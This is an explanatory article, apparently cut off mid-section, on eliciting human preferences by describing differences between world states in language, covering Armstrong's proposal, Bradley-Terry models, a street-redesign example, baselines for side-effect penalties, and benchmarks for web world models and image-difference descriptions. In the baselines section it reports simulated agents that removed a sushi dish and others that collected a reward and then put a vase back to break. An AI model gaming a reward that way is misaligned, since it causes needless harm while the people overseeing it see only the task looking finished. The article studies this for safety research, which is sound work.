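# Eliciting human preferences by describing differences between world states in language

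## What it means to ask people about a difference between two situations

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions or offering them choices. An AI system can do this by comparing two situations, such as a street today and the same street after a planned rebuilding, describing in ordinary language how they differ, and asking people which they would rather have. Their answers inform a model of what they care about, which can then help choose among plans that nobody has voted on.

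Such questions are needed because a short instruction specifies so little. In a forum post of 14 July 2017, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave the example of "make this world richer and less unequal", a goal he called very unsafe. Many worlds would meet that goal and still horrify the person who set it. A world in which six survivors split an enormous fortune evenly would be both richer per head and less unequal than ours.

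### Why a difference rather than a full description

Armstrong argued that describing the desired world in full would not repair the instruction, because people know too little about worlds, including their own. They misjudge what causes what. Many firm political positions, in his view, depend on denying that some trade-off exists, so a person may ask for a world that could never exist. People also know only a fraction of the basic statistics of the present world, and would not recognise a complete description of it. If they read a complete description of the world they had asked for, they would find it very different from what they meant.

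The instruction makes most sense as a description of a change to this world that adds wealth and reduces inequality. A world state is everything that is true of a situation at a given moment or, in practice, the part of it that a system represents. The baseline is the state used for comparison, usually the present but sometimes what would happen if the system did nothing. A state difference is the list of things that change, appear or disappear between two states. A difference description conveys all or part of that list in ordinary language.

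One preference can correspond to several different questions, and the baseline determines which one to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat, which is ambiguous because a person can have both. The encyclopedia's *Preference Logic* (2025) summarizes how the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright dealt with such cases in 1963, by reading a preference as a set of attitudes to changes. On this reading, someone who has both animals would rather give up the cat than the dog. Someone who has only a dog would rather keep it than swap it for a cat, and someone who has only a cat would rather swap it for a dog. Someone who has neither would rather get only a dog than only a cat.

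When people state a preference between two situations, they also assume that everything else is equal. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* preference. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, as he explains in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (Hansson, 2009), and not that any round table is better than any square one. Similarly, someone can prefer red wine to white in this sense and still refuse the red if it is poisoned.

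People who read a description of a difference will assume that anything it doesn't mention is unchanged. This allows the description to be short, but it also makes it easy to mislead someone without saying anything false. The February 2017 post *True understanding comes from passing exams* gives the example of a strategy that will reduce the incidence of cancer because everyone will be dead. It also gives an example of the opposite failure, a sentence about the ratios of several obscure proteins that may well be true but is useless to a layman and not much more useful to an expert.

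### Armstrong's formulation

Armstrong's July 2017 post formalizes the idea, starting with a test of accuracy, A(h, s, w, w′), where h is a particular person at a particular time and place, s is a sentence, and w and w′ are two worlds. The test is true if s, when h reads it, is an understandable and accurate description of the difference between the worlds. Because the result depends on the person, the same sentence can pass for a traffic engineer and fail for her neighbour.

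The sentence about proteins fails this test for nearly everyone. The cancer sentence is a harder case because what it states is true and easy to understand. Armstrong handled omissions separately, by adding a second AI, a "devil's advocate", to raise important facts missing from the description. He also did not build the accuracy test. He had earlier proposed treating understanding as the ability to answer questions, and in the July post he assumed that some sufficient measure of this kind exists.

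Whole worlds are too large to compare item by item, so the next move replaces each world ω with a model of it, M(ω). The model consists of variables x₁, x₂ and so on, and each variable xᵢ has a description sᵢ in words. Now take the present world w and some other world ω whose models agree almost everywhere and differ only in a small set I of variables. Armstrong counts the descriptions as understandable if the following is true:

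A(h, {sᵢ, M(w)ᵢ, M(ω)ᵢ | i ∈ I}, w, ω)

A short list of the changed variables, with each one's name, old value and new value, must give the person a good account of how the two worlds differ. The list must be short because nobody could take in four hundred changes, even if every one were accurate.

The variables must also matter to people, judging by the variables' descriptions. Armstrong says that "human happiness" belongs in such a model and "electron density of Saturn" does not. A few weeks earlier, in *Understanding the important facts*, Armstrong (2017) had suggested a more exact definition of "important". A person understands the important facts about a world if no short statement that improved their understanding would also radically change their assessment of it. Someone who thinks a world sounds delightful, but would change their mind on hearing that brain slugs control its inhabitants,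 has not understood the important facts.

Once the variables are defined, an instruction can be translated into requirements on them. "Richer and less unequal" might become a higher median income and a smaller gap between the top and the bottom. Armstrong would check the translation by comparing how people interpret the original instruction with how they interpret the changes in the variables. The AI would then have to search for a world that meets the requirements, and that search has its own risks.

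Armstrong acknowledged that a description sᵢ is accurate only in worlds that differ little from the present one. "Everyone is healthy" is clear enough on an ordinary street but much less clear in a world where people live as software. A world could therefore score well on every variable and still be horrible to live in. He also acknowledged that the list may lack something people care about a great deal but never think about, because it has always been in the background of their lives. He later worked on the first problem under the name "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept to situations unlike those in which it was learned. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers this work. His later research agenda returned to simple comparisons, starting from what *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes as "partial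 preferences", which are judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the picture of the situation that the person had in mind.

The July 2017 post is a proposal, with no experiment or working system. It doesn't explain how to predict a person's next answer from their earlier ones. For that, the procedure needs components that other people developed, mostly for other purposes.

### The models a working system needs

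To compare the present with a possible future, a system needs a world model, which predicts the state that will follow from a given state and action. To write the comparison down, it needs a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text and can therefore write and judge sentences. Recent work often combines the two. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language world model generates text predicting what an AI agent will observe next, given the history so far and the agent's current action. If the agent taps a button in a phone app, the model writes out the screen that should appear. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that describes a finite set of possible outcomes and assigns a probability to each. This variant is more useful for a street redesign because nobody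 can be sure how it will affect traffic.

These models represent texts and images as embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) represent each option in a choice by 4,096 such numbers. Subtracting one option's list from the other's gives a difference, but a person couldn't read it because no single number in it stands for trees.

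A preference model predicts which of two options a person will choose. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give the first option a value u and the second a value v. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that the person chooses the first:

P(first) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eᵛ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − v)))

*RENEW* (2026), a paper on improving world models with human comparisons, gives the formula in both of these forms. The form on the right is the logistic function of the difference in value. Equal values give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Anything that adds the same amount to both options cancels out. The formula therefore suits difference descriptions, because the features that two world states share don't affect the result and the system never has to value a whole world.

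The usual way to assign values to options is to multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable. But those choices can be hard to interpret, because options tend to differ in many ways at once. In an example from Wojtowicz and colleagues, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would guess that the student wants small classes and the liberal arts. Hardly anyone would suggest that the student likes names near the start of the alphabet, yet a standard preference model over a common set of features treats both explanations as equally plausible. Much of the case for putting differences into words is that a language model could help with this problem, because it already contains a good deal of information about which reasons people tend to have.

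A preference model cannot replace a world model, even when both give probabilities. Shi and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. They began with a language world model whose estimates of the chance of an accident were off by 2.4 percentage points on unseen layouts. They then trained it further on truthful comparisons, in which a judge picked whichever of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened, using the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the judge's choices. This moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated variations of the situation. An outcome can win such comparisons because it resembles what happened more than the alternative does, even if it is unlikely. The experiment covers one task, one model and one judge, but more comparisons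 would not have helped, because the problem comes from the formula's best fit to such comparisons. A system that asks people about futures should get its forecasts and its preferences from separate sources.

### A worked example: redesigning a street

Suppose a city proposes to rebuild a street, and a world model predicts three changes: travel time along the street will fall from 12 minutes to 9, parking from 40 spaces to 25, and mature trees from 20 to 8. Suppose also that residents' earlier answers have produced a weight for each change. All the figures are invented.

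| Feature | Today | After the redesign | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey time | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes saved | 0.4 per minute saved | +1.2 |
| Parking | 40 spaces | 25 spaces | 15 spaces lost | −0.02 per space lost | −0.3 |
| Mature trees | 20 | 8 | 12 trees lost | −0.1 per tree lost | −1.2 |
| Value difference | | | | | −0.3 |

In Armstrong's notation, the set I holds three variables, and everything else about the street has the same value in M(w) and M(ω). A difference description might read: "The journey takes 9 minutes instead of 12. There are 15 fewer parking spaces and 12 fewer mature trees." The baseline is the current street, so residents decide whether to accept the change. The value difference is 1.2 − 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.3, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the chance that a resident accepts is 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 43%.

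The weights act as exchange rates, so one minute saved is worth four trees or twenty parking spaces. If the planners cut down nine trees instead of twelve, the gains and losses would cancel and the chance of acceptance would rise to 50%.

If the description leaves out the trees, the resident assumes that they stay, the value difference becomes +0.9, and the predicted chance of acceptance rises from 43% to 71%, even though every word of the description is true. By the criterion in *Understanding the important facts*, the trees are important if learning about them would radically change the resident's assessment. For many residents, a drop from 71% to 43% would be a radical change.

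The larger the weights, the more closely people's choices follow the listed features and the less random they look. Doubling all three weights keeps the exchange rates the same but changes the value difference to −0.6 and lowers the chance of acceptance to about 35%. The formula also doesn't settle what the 43% refers to, which a council would want to know. It could be one resident who wavers, or a street where 43% of households are firmly in favour and the rest firmly against.

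Adding up the values assumes that each tree is worth the same, whether it is the first or the last to be removed, and that a tree's value doesn't depend on the parking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding weighted values requires strong assumptions about the independence of preferences. Independence looks doubtful for trees, since eight trees may still provide the shade on a street that a single tree can't.

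The best defence of the simple sum is that finding the best outcome can be impractical without some such structure. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that if we know only that people never mind having more of a good thing, finding the best outcome for just two people can require exponentially more information as the number of attributes grows. They also found that none of the language-model predictors they tested was more accurate than the simple sum, even with access to participants' answers and written explanations. These results are encouraging for transplant policy, but they do not show that residents value trees in the same additive way.

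### The steps, and which of them exist

In the street example the changes, the wording and the weights all arrived ready-made. A real system has to produce them, and the full procedure runs as follows:

1. Find the state difference between the baseline and the other world state.
2. Put it into words.
3. Work out which of the differences matter to the people concerned.
4. Ask them which state they prefer.
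5. Fit a preference model to their answers.
6. Check that people understood the description, that it left out nothing important, and that the model predicts held-out choices, meaning choices that played no part in the fitting.
7. Use the model to choose an action.

Researchers have built versions of every step, though the checks on understanding and omission are the least developed. The first two steps exist together in software that operates websites. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a world model to predict, in plain language, only what an action would change on a web page, because most of a page stays the same after a click. The world model in *DynaWeb* (2026) also predicts a description of the changes, then applies them to the current page to produce the next one. Neither system involves asking people anything in this part of its design. In Chae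 and colleagues' system, another language model scores the predicted outcomes against the user's instruction, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action.

For the third step, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) uses a language model to propose preferences that would explain why a person acts differently in two scenes when their instruction does not account for the change. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used language models to generate open-ended questions and invented borderline cases for users, whose replies were often more informative than instructions they wrote unaided. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined questioning users with fitting a model of their preferences. A language model extracts the relevant features and words the questions,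 while a statistical procedure selects the questions whose answers should be most informative.

No known published system joins all seven steps. Several come close but fall short in different ways. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the overall results of a heart transplant system, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness, instead of asking which of two patients should get a heart. They used about 40 questions per participant to find a set of weights for each person, combined the weights into one utility function, and computed an allocation policy to suit it. Measured by that utility function, their policy achieves 0.95 of the best result possible with hindsight, compared with 0.66 for current US policy. Their system covers asking people, fitting a utility function and acting on it, for outcomes that matter. However, the researchers fixed the list of attributes beforehand,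 so the system never has to discover a difference that nobody thought to include.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted futures to choose actions in a car-racing game. The system learns a simulator from recordings of past drives, and a person drives in it for a few minutes to produce possible futures. People then choose between pairs of short clips and give a reason, such as that one car ran onto the grass. A Bradley–Terry model learns from these answers, and a planner uses it to drive. The system doesn't describe the differences between the two futures in words, so people have to spot them by watching, which is feasible for a few seconds of driving but not for a city.

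Wojtowicz and colleagues use language to describe differences between options. Their method finds and names preference dimensions, which are ways options differ that people may care about, such as privacy or emotional depth. They then ask people to choose between options, fit a model to the choices and test it on held-out ones. But the options are moral dilemmas and films from existing collections, so no world model predicts them, and the result isn't used to choose an action.

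## Finding what differs between two states

### Choosing the baseline

To list what a plan would change, a system needs a baseline to compare the plan's outcome with. Suppose a disease is spreading among the trees on the street from the worked example, and traffic is growing. If the city does nothing, 5 of the 20 mature trees will die over the next few years and the journey will slow from 12 minutes to 14. The redesign would still leave 8 trees, 25 parking spaces and a 9-minute journey. A rival plan that changes only the signals and junctions would leave 14 trees, all 40 parking spaces and a 10-minute journey. These figures are also imaginary, and the table uses the same weights as before.

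| Baseline | Journey time | Parking | Mature trees | Value difference | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The street today | 3 minutes shorter | 15 fewer | 12 fewer | −0.3 | 43% |
| The street if the city does nothing | 5 minutes shorter | 15 fewer | 7 fewer | +1.0 | 73% |
| The street under the rival plan | 1 minute shorter | 15 fewer | 6 fewer | −0.5 | 38% |

Every row describes the same redesigned street. If we compare it with today's street, we count the loss of five trees against the redesign, even though the disease would kill them anyway, and we miss the two minutes of extra delay that the redesign prevents.

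As long as the simple sum of values holds, the baseline can't change which plan has the highest value, because it shifts every plan's value by the same amount. It does change the list that people read and the share of them likely to accept. Today's street is a practical baseline because anyone can go and look at it, while the other two are predictions and can be wrong.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared baselines for a different purpose. They wanted to stop AI agents from doing needless damage while carrying out a task, so they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

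r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state deviates from s′, and β is the weight on that deviation.

In one simulation, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. If the starting state is the baseline, the agent therefore has an incentive to take the dish away, and it learned to do so with two of the three measures of deviation. Using what would happen if the agent did nothing as the baseline removes this incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too.

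But inaction is a bad baseline in another simulation, where a vase is moving toward the end of a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

To fix this, the researchers compared each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline counts each effect once, when the agent causes it, and no agent trained with it put the vase back. Without a correction, though, it misses delayed effects. When an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase hasn't broken yet, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the damage. So the method runs both states forward with the agent idle and compares the two futures.

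Inaction can also be a strange baseline. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee. The problem is milder for a city street, where "doing nothing" could mean only skipping a redesign or also stopping pruning and road repairs, and the trees would fare differently in each case.

Krakovna and colleagues also had to decide how to measure the size of a difference. A simple test of whether the agent can get back to the baseline gives the same answer for one broken vase as for a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages over all possible states x:

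d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can reach state x from state s, and |S| is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it scores higher. The measure worked well in small grid worlds where the researchers had a perfect model of what inaction would lead to. It is limited as a basis for asking people questions because it produces only a number, and people can't say whether they would accept a deviation of 0.2 without knowing what had changed.

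### Matching items and listing the changes

To list the changes, a system has to work out which items in the two states correspond. Chae and colleagues did this for web pages using the accessibility tree, a text outline from the browser that gives each element's name, location, and role, such as "link" or "button". They paired the elements before an action with those after it using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching two lists with the least total mismatch. They measured the mismatch between two elements by whether their names and roles agree and how far apart they are.

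Suppose pairing two elements carries a penalty of 1 if their names differ, 1 if their roles differ, and 0.1 for each place they are apart in the list. A shop page has a link "Cart (0)" followed by a button "Add to cart". After a user clicks the button, the page has a link "Cart (1)", the same button, and a new link "Checkout", in that order. Pairing "Cart (0)" with "Cart (1)" has a penalty of 1.0 because their names differ. Pairing it with "Checkout" has a penalty of 1.2 because "Checkout" is also two places away. The button pairs with itself at no penalty. The matching with the lowest total penalty therefore correctly reports one updated element (the cart link) and one added element (the checkout link).

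If the two links had also swapped positions on the page, the costs would have swapped too, and the system would have reported that the cart had turned into a checkout link and that a new cart had appeared.

Similar mistakes are possible on a street. If the city fells a mature tree and plants a sapling in the same spot, one matching rule gives "tree updated" and another gives "mature tree removed, sapling added". Both descriptions are defensible, but a resident might react quite differently to them.

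Chae and colleagues' program turns the matching into a list of updated, deleted and added elements. If the new page is much longer than the old one, or the matching pairs every new element, the program uses the whole new page instead. A language model then rewrites the result as a short passage of prose.

The point of all this was to produce training data. To get enough of it, the researchers had a language model invent 870 user instructions and had an agent attempt them, which gave about 14,000 examples of a page, an action and a description of what changed. They then trained a second, fairly small language model to write the description from the instruction, the page and the action alone. This second model is the world model. (Its task is to describe one pair of states; finding how two whole sets of examples differ is a separate problem.)

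To choose an action, the agent samples 20 possible actions and keeps the three most frequent. The world model describes what each action would change, and the value function, a model that scores outcomes, rates the three descriptions.

### How well models predict changes

Chae and colleagues first tested whether the language models of 2024 could predict what an action would do to a web page. They showed four models a page, an action and two candidate next pages, one real and one similar but wrong. The models picked the real one 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, the models had to choose the right action from ten. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw where each action led.

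On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, predicting and scoring the outcomes of actions raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. Another agent, which tried actions on the site and backtracked, reached 19.2% but took over five times as long per task. This approach also doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or cutting down a tree.

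The most relevant result for difference descriptions comes from a smaller comparison on 200 tasks. The full system, which uses descriptions of predicted changes, succeeded on 22.0%. The success rate was 18.0% without any predicted outcomes and 14.5% with a world model that predicted the whole next page. A gap of four points is only eight tasks, so the exact figures mean little. Still, only the descriptions of changes seemed to help, since predicting the whole page did no better than leaving predictions out.

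Those descriptions covered only 43% of the sentences in the true outcomes, compared with 34% for GPT-4o without special training. In elicitation, such omissions would mislead people just as leaving out the trees did in the street example. Of 50 wrong predictions the researchers examined, 42% contained things that would not be there, such as products the shop didn't sell, and 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

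The models discussed so far are more than two years old. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a harder version of the two-page test. The world model writes down its prediction, and a separate judge uses it to choose which of two pages is the real outcome, without seeing the current page or the action. The wrong page, which serves as the baseline, is now the result of a different action from the same starting point. GPT-4o scores 49.4%, an existing web world model called WebDreamer scores 74.5%, and a new model trained to make the judge's choice easy scores 80.8%. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the full page scores 47.8%, which agrees with what Chae and colleagues found about predicting everything.

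The new model also helps an agent choose actions. On a smaller set of WebArena tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 13.9% of the time when it took the first action it generated, 21.8% when it ranked five candidates, and 28.5% when the ranking also used the predicted outcomes.

This training method suits action selection better than elicitation because it rewards the model for any detail that identifies the right page. The model could earn the reward by giving the page's title without mentioning a charge to the user's credit card.

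Prediction remains difficult in broader tests. In the benchmark published with *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026, judges grade predictions against what happened in seven kinds of software environment. The best scores were 58.7 out of 100 overall, 54.7 for web pages and 37.8 for search results. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities they graded. The tested models have successors by now, so these scores are a lower bound on what is possible at the end of 2026.

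Even recognising a change after it has happened is hard for models. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could restore the order of three shuffled screenshots from a desktop session. The best model got 65.1% of the ordinary cases right, compared with less than 20% for guessing. In the same month, the best agents completed over 85% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work, exceeding the human score. An agent can misread a screen and still finish its task if the mistake doesn't affect a decision, but a system that asks people about changes would include the mistake in its question.

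Pillai and colleagues also point out that a screenshot shows only part of a computer's state. For example, a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. Even a model that was good at comparing images would miss most of what matters in that case if it had only the screenshots.

### Who judges the predicted outcome

In these systems a model scores the outcome, whereas in elicitation a person would judge it. Chae and colleagues trained their value function to estimate how much of a task is complete, so the correct score for the third step of a ten-step task is 0.3. This score only measures progress towards a goal that somebody has already stated. It would not be expected to fall if one way of booking a hotel also signed the user up for a newsletter.

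Describing changes seems to make a model a better judge. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to look at screenshots from an agent's whole attempt at a task, describe what changed on screen, and mark each step as helpful or not. Learning to describe the changes made its verdicts more accurate. A language model also uses the descriptions to maintain a guidebook to the software and create harder tasks for the agent to practise. With this training, the agent's success rate on five applications rose from 11.3% to 34.5%, although the gain comes from the whole training scheme, not only the descriptions. Unlike Chae and colleagues' world model, the judging model in *SEAgent* describes changes that have already happened.

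Even with perfect predictions, a model can misjudge whether an action helps. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tutorial for each task and varied what the judging model was shown. With one mid-sized model and up to 50 steps per task, agents succeeded 57.4% of the time without predictions, 57.5% to 58.0% when the judge was shown real screenshots of what would happen up to three steps ahead, and 51.5% to 54.0% when it was given text predictions. The researchers traced many failures to the judge, which often could not tell from the real future screenshots whether the task was progressing or complete.

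This is a serious objection to using world models to help agents that have good instructions, but a weaker one to using them for elicitation. A tutorial explains how to reach a known goal, whereas elicitation is needed because nobody has fully specified the goal. A resident choosing between two versions of a street needs to know what each would be like, which a guide to rebuilding streets wouldn't describe.

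If a person replaced the judge, they would have to judge 150 outcomes for a single task with fifty steps and three candidate actions per step. That is too many, so people would have to compare the results of whole plans instead, and those results are many steps away.

### Predicting edits over many steps

Long predictions go wrong in two main ways. The simpler one is faulty copying. Suppose a model represents a situation as 200 facts and rewrites all of them after every action, copying each unchanged fact correctly 99.9% of the time. After ten actions, about two facts will have changed by mistake. If the actions really changed three things, comparing the first and last states will show about five differences, two of them false.

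Errors can also accumulate because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If a model wrongly predicts that a company has run out of money, it may then predict that the company can't hire anyone, and later that its product falls behind. Chae and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched several steps ahead, and they had their agent take real actions for the deeper steps instead.

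A model that predicts only the changes avoids the copying errors, provided that something else keeps track of the rest. DynaWeb does this for web pages. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) does it for screenshots of office software. One model writes a description of what an action will change, and another redraws the affected parts of the screen and preserves the rest.

In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use ordinary code to update the state. Their model reads a text description of the current state and a sequence of planned actions, then writes a list of insertions, updates and deletions for each action in one pass. The code applies these edits in order. This reduces both sources of error, because facts that no edit mentions carry over exactly and the model never receives its own predicted states as input.

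In a business simulation, this system scored 93.8 out of 100 one step ahead and 81.7 ten steps ahead. A version that predicted one step at a time scored 92.2 and 72.2. Some of the difference comes from additional training, since the average gap was only about 3 points when both versions had the same training.

The researchers also planted a false claim in the starting description, that $5,000 was being lost each week. This error lowered the step-by-step version's score by 11.1 points on average and the edit-based system's by 1.7. Before its final stage of training, the edit-based system lost 5.4 points, so its resistance to the error comes partly from its design and partly from its training.

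In a set of text adventure games, the edit-based system predicted the game's score one step ahead less accurately than a model that worked step by step from the raw history, with an error of 1.3 points compared with 0.2. Twenty steps ahead, the edit-based system was more accurate, with an error of 2.2 compared with 4.7. Writing edits instead of complete states helped a stronger model less. On one measure of factual accuracy, it raised a small model's score from 0.499 to 0.556 and GPT-5.2's from 0.597 to 0.625. Perhaps copying errors will matter less as models improve.

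A stored state also records changes that nobody can see at the time. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of deleting a file called report.txt. The computer may display nothing, but an attempt to open the file many steps later should fail. In their system, a model proposes updates to the state, and a program tests them on a copy and commits them only if they break no rules. The system treats anything missing from its record as unknown rather than absent. A system that questions people should probably do the same, and tell them it has no forecast for noise instead of letting them assume the street will be as quiet as before.

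*StateCraft* (Venturoli, Savov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated file manager, in which one model updates a stored graph of folders and another draws the screen. When the user deletes files, the graph records that they are now in the trash, so they appear there if the user looks. Even after 512 actions, revisited folders had a similarity of about 0.9 out of 1 to their first appearance. Rival systems scored 0.5 to 0.6, and two unrelated folders would score about 0.5.

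Most of these systems predict a single outcome, which is reasonable for a file manager but less so for traffic. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, built a world model for a survival game out of small rules in code. Each rule has a condition and an effect, and predicts only the attributes it governs. The rule for zombies, for instance, gives a probability for each place a zombie might move to next. In 16 of 23 scenarios, the model was better than a strong earlier method at ranking true next states above false ones. A city could more honestly give its residents a list of possible traffic changes with probabilities than a single prediction.

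However, the model treats the attributes as independent given the current state and the action. On a street, for example, the futures with the fastest traffic may also be the noisiest, but separate probabilities for speed and noise would not show this.

Software and games also come with a ready-made list of what they contain. A web page has an accessibility tree and a file manager has folders, but somebody has to decide what to include in a record of a street. In Long and colleagues' system, every update must refer to a variable already declared in the record. If the record has no variable for shade, felling the street's trees will never produce an update about shade.

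## Putting the difference into words

Once a system has found a difference between states, it has to describe it in sentences people can read. It may compare two single states, such as a street in two photographs, or two sets of states, such as a hundred ways the street might turn out under one plan and a hundred under another.

A forecast of an action's effects should cover a set of possible outcomes, so comparing two actions often means comparing two sets. Suppose the city simulates the redesign and the signals-only plan once each, and a water main happens to burst in the second simulation. An accurate description of how the two outcomes differ would make the burst main look like an effect of changing the signals.

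### Describing a single pair of states

For *Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images*, Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) collected 13,192 pairs of frames from surveillance videos and paid people to describe all the differences they could see. The descriptions averaged 1.86 sentences per pair, with about 11 words per sentence.

A system that imitates these descriptions has to decide which changes to mention. The researchers' program compared each pair of frames pixel by pixel and grouped neighbouring changed pixels into clusters, which roughly matched the objects that had moved, appeared or disappeared. There were usually more clusters than sentences in people's descriptions. Some of the extra clusters were real changes that people hadn't found noticeable enough to describe, even though the instructions asked them to describe everything. So the model learned which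 clusters people tend to mention and wrote one sentence about each of the most likely ones.

It judged how noticeable a cluster was only by its size and dimensions. These may be a reasonable guide to what people notice in surveillance footage, but not to what they care about. For example, a new parking charge might matter to people even though it changes only a few pixels on a sign.

The system also has to choose a level of abstraction. When several parked cars have moved, one person may list them and another may write "the row of cars". If a street loses 12 of its 20 mature trees, the system could list twelve separate items, or write "12 fewer mature trees" or "the avenue is gone". The twelve items are tedious to read, and "the avenue is gone" makes the loss sound total when eight trees are still standing.

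A language model could also write "there will be less shade", even if the record of the street has no variable for shade. This would be useful, since residents may care more about shade than about the number of trees. But the language model would be making a new prediction when it was supposed to be summarising, without any support from the world model.

Making these choices is most of the task when a program has already listed the changes, as with the web agent whose language model turns such a list into prose. A system that has only images must also detect what changed.

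### How well models describe changes between images

Researchers used to score descriptions by how many words and phrases they shared with a description written by a person. This works badly because people describe the same change in different words. When Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared one person's descriptions with two other people's, the overlap was only 0.08 on a common measure that runs from 0 to 1. Their model's full descriptions scored 0.06, so by this measure the model looks almost as good as a person. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) points out that such measures also don't clearly show whether a description has omitted, reversed or invented a change. For example, "the street gains twelve trees" shares most of its words with "the street loses twelve trees".

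Wan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead. Each of their 1,756 questions shows two images and four statements: a true change, two plausible false ones and a claim that nothing changed. The 11 models they tested answered between 35.8% and 89.6% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. On questions about things that had appeared or disappeared, no model scored above 79.6%.

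Even that figure may overstate the ability being tested. Without the images, a simple rule that used only the capital letters and punctuation in the statements got 61.2% of those questions right, almost as many as GPT-5.4, which was given the images and got 61.7%.

Choosing a description is also easier than writing one. In *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026), the best model, GPT-5-thinking, answered 77.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 95.5% for people and 43.3% for guessing. When GPT-5-thinking wrote its own descriptions, a judging model accepted only 43.0% of them.

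Kim and colleagues also had a related model, GPT-5-main, describe the relevant differences before answering a question about the two images. This lowered its accuracy from 71.3% to 71.0%. The model often wrote that there was no difference and then gave a wrong answer, even though it could still look at the images. A resident who had only the written description could not notice the mistake.

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most informative test for elicitation. Models list, in their own words, the differences between two screenshots of a web page. In 3,900 pairs, a program changed one property of one element, such as its colour, spacing or wording. Another 500 pairs were identical, so any difference a model reported was false. The table shows six of the 13 models.

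| Model | True changes found | Identical pairs with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.2% | 0% |

The last row shows why both columns are necessary. InternVL made no false reports because it reported almost nothing.

The number of pixels that changed barely correlated with whether models noticed the change (−0.08). The kind of change mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of changes in wording, but no model found more than 26.7% of changes in colour gradients. This is mildly reassuring, because a new price or condition is a change in wording, and few people would base a decision on a gradient. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so error rates are probably lower now.

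*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe and locate small changes, then catalogued its remaining errors. When an earring disappeared from a picture, the model described a missing bouquet instead. It also described objects that had moved as removed or replaced, and it miscounted when a scene held many similar objects. In a preference question, the bouquet mistake would do more harm than saying nothing, because the person would weigh up losing a bouquet that isn't going to disappear, without being told about the earring.

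### Describing two sets of outcomes

In 2022, Ruiqi Zhong, Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt built a system that describes how two collections of texts differ. The system could also compare two actions if each possible outcome were described in a short text.

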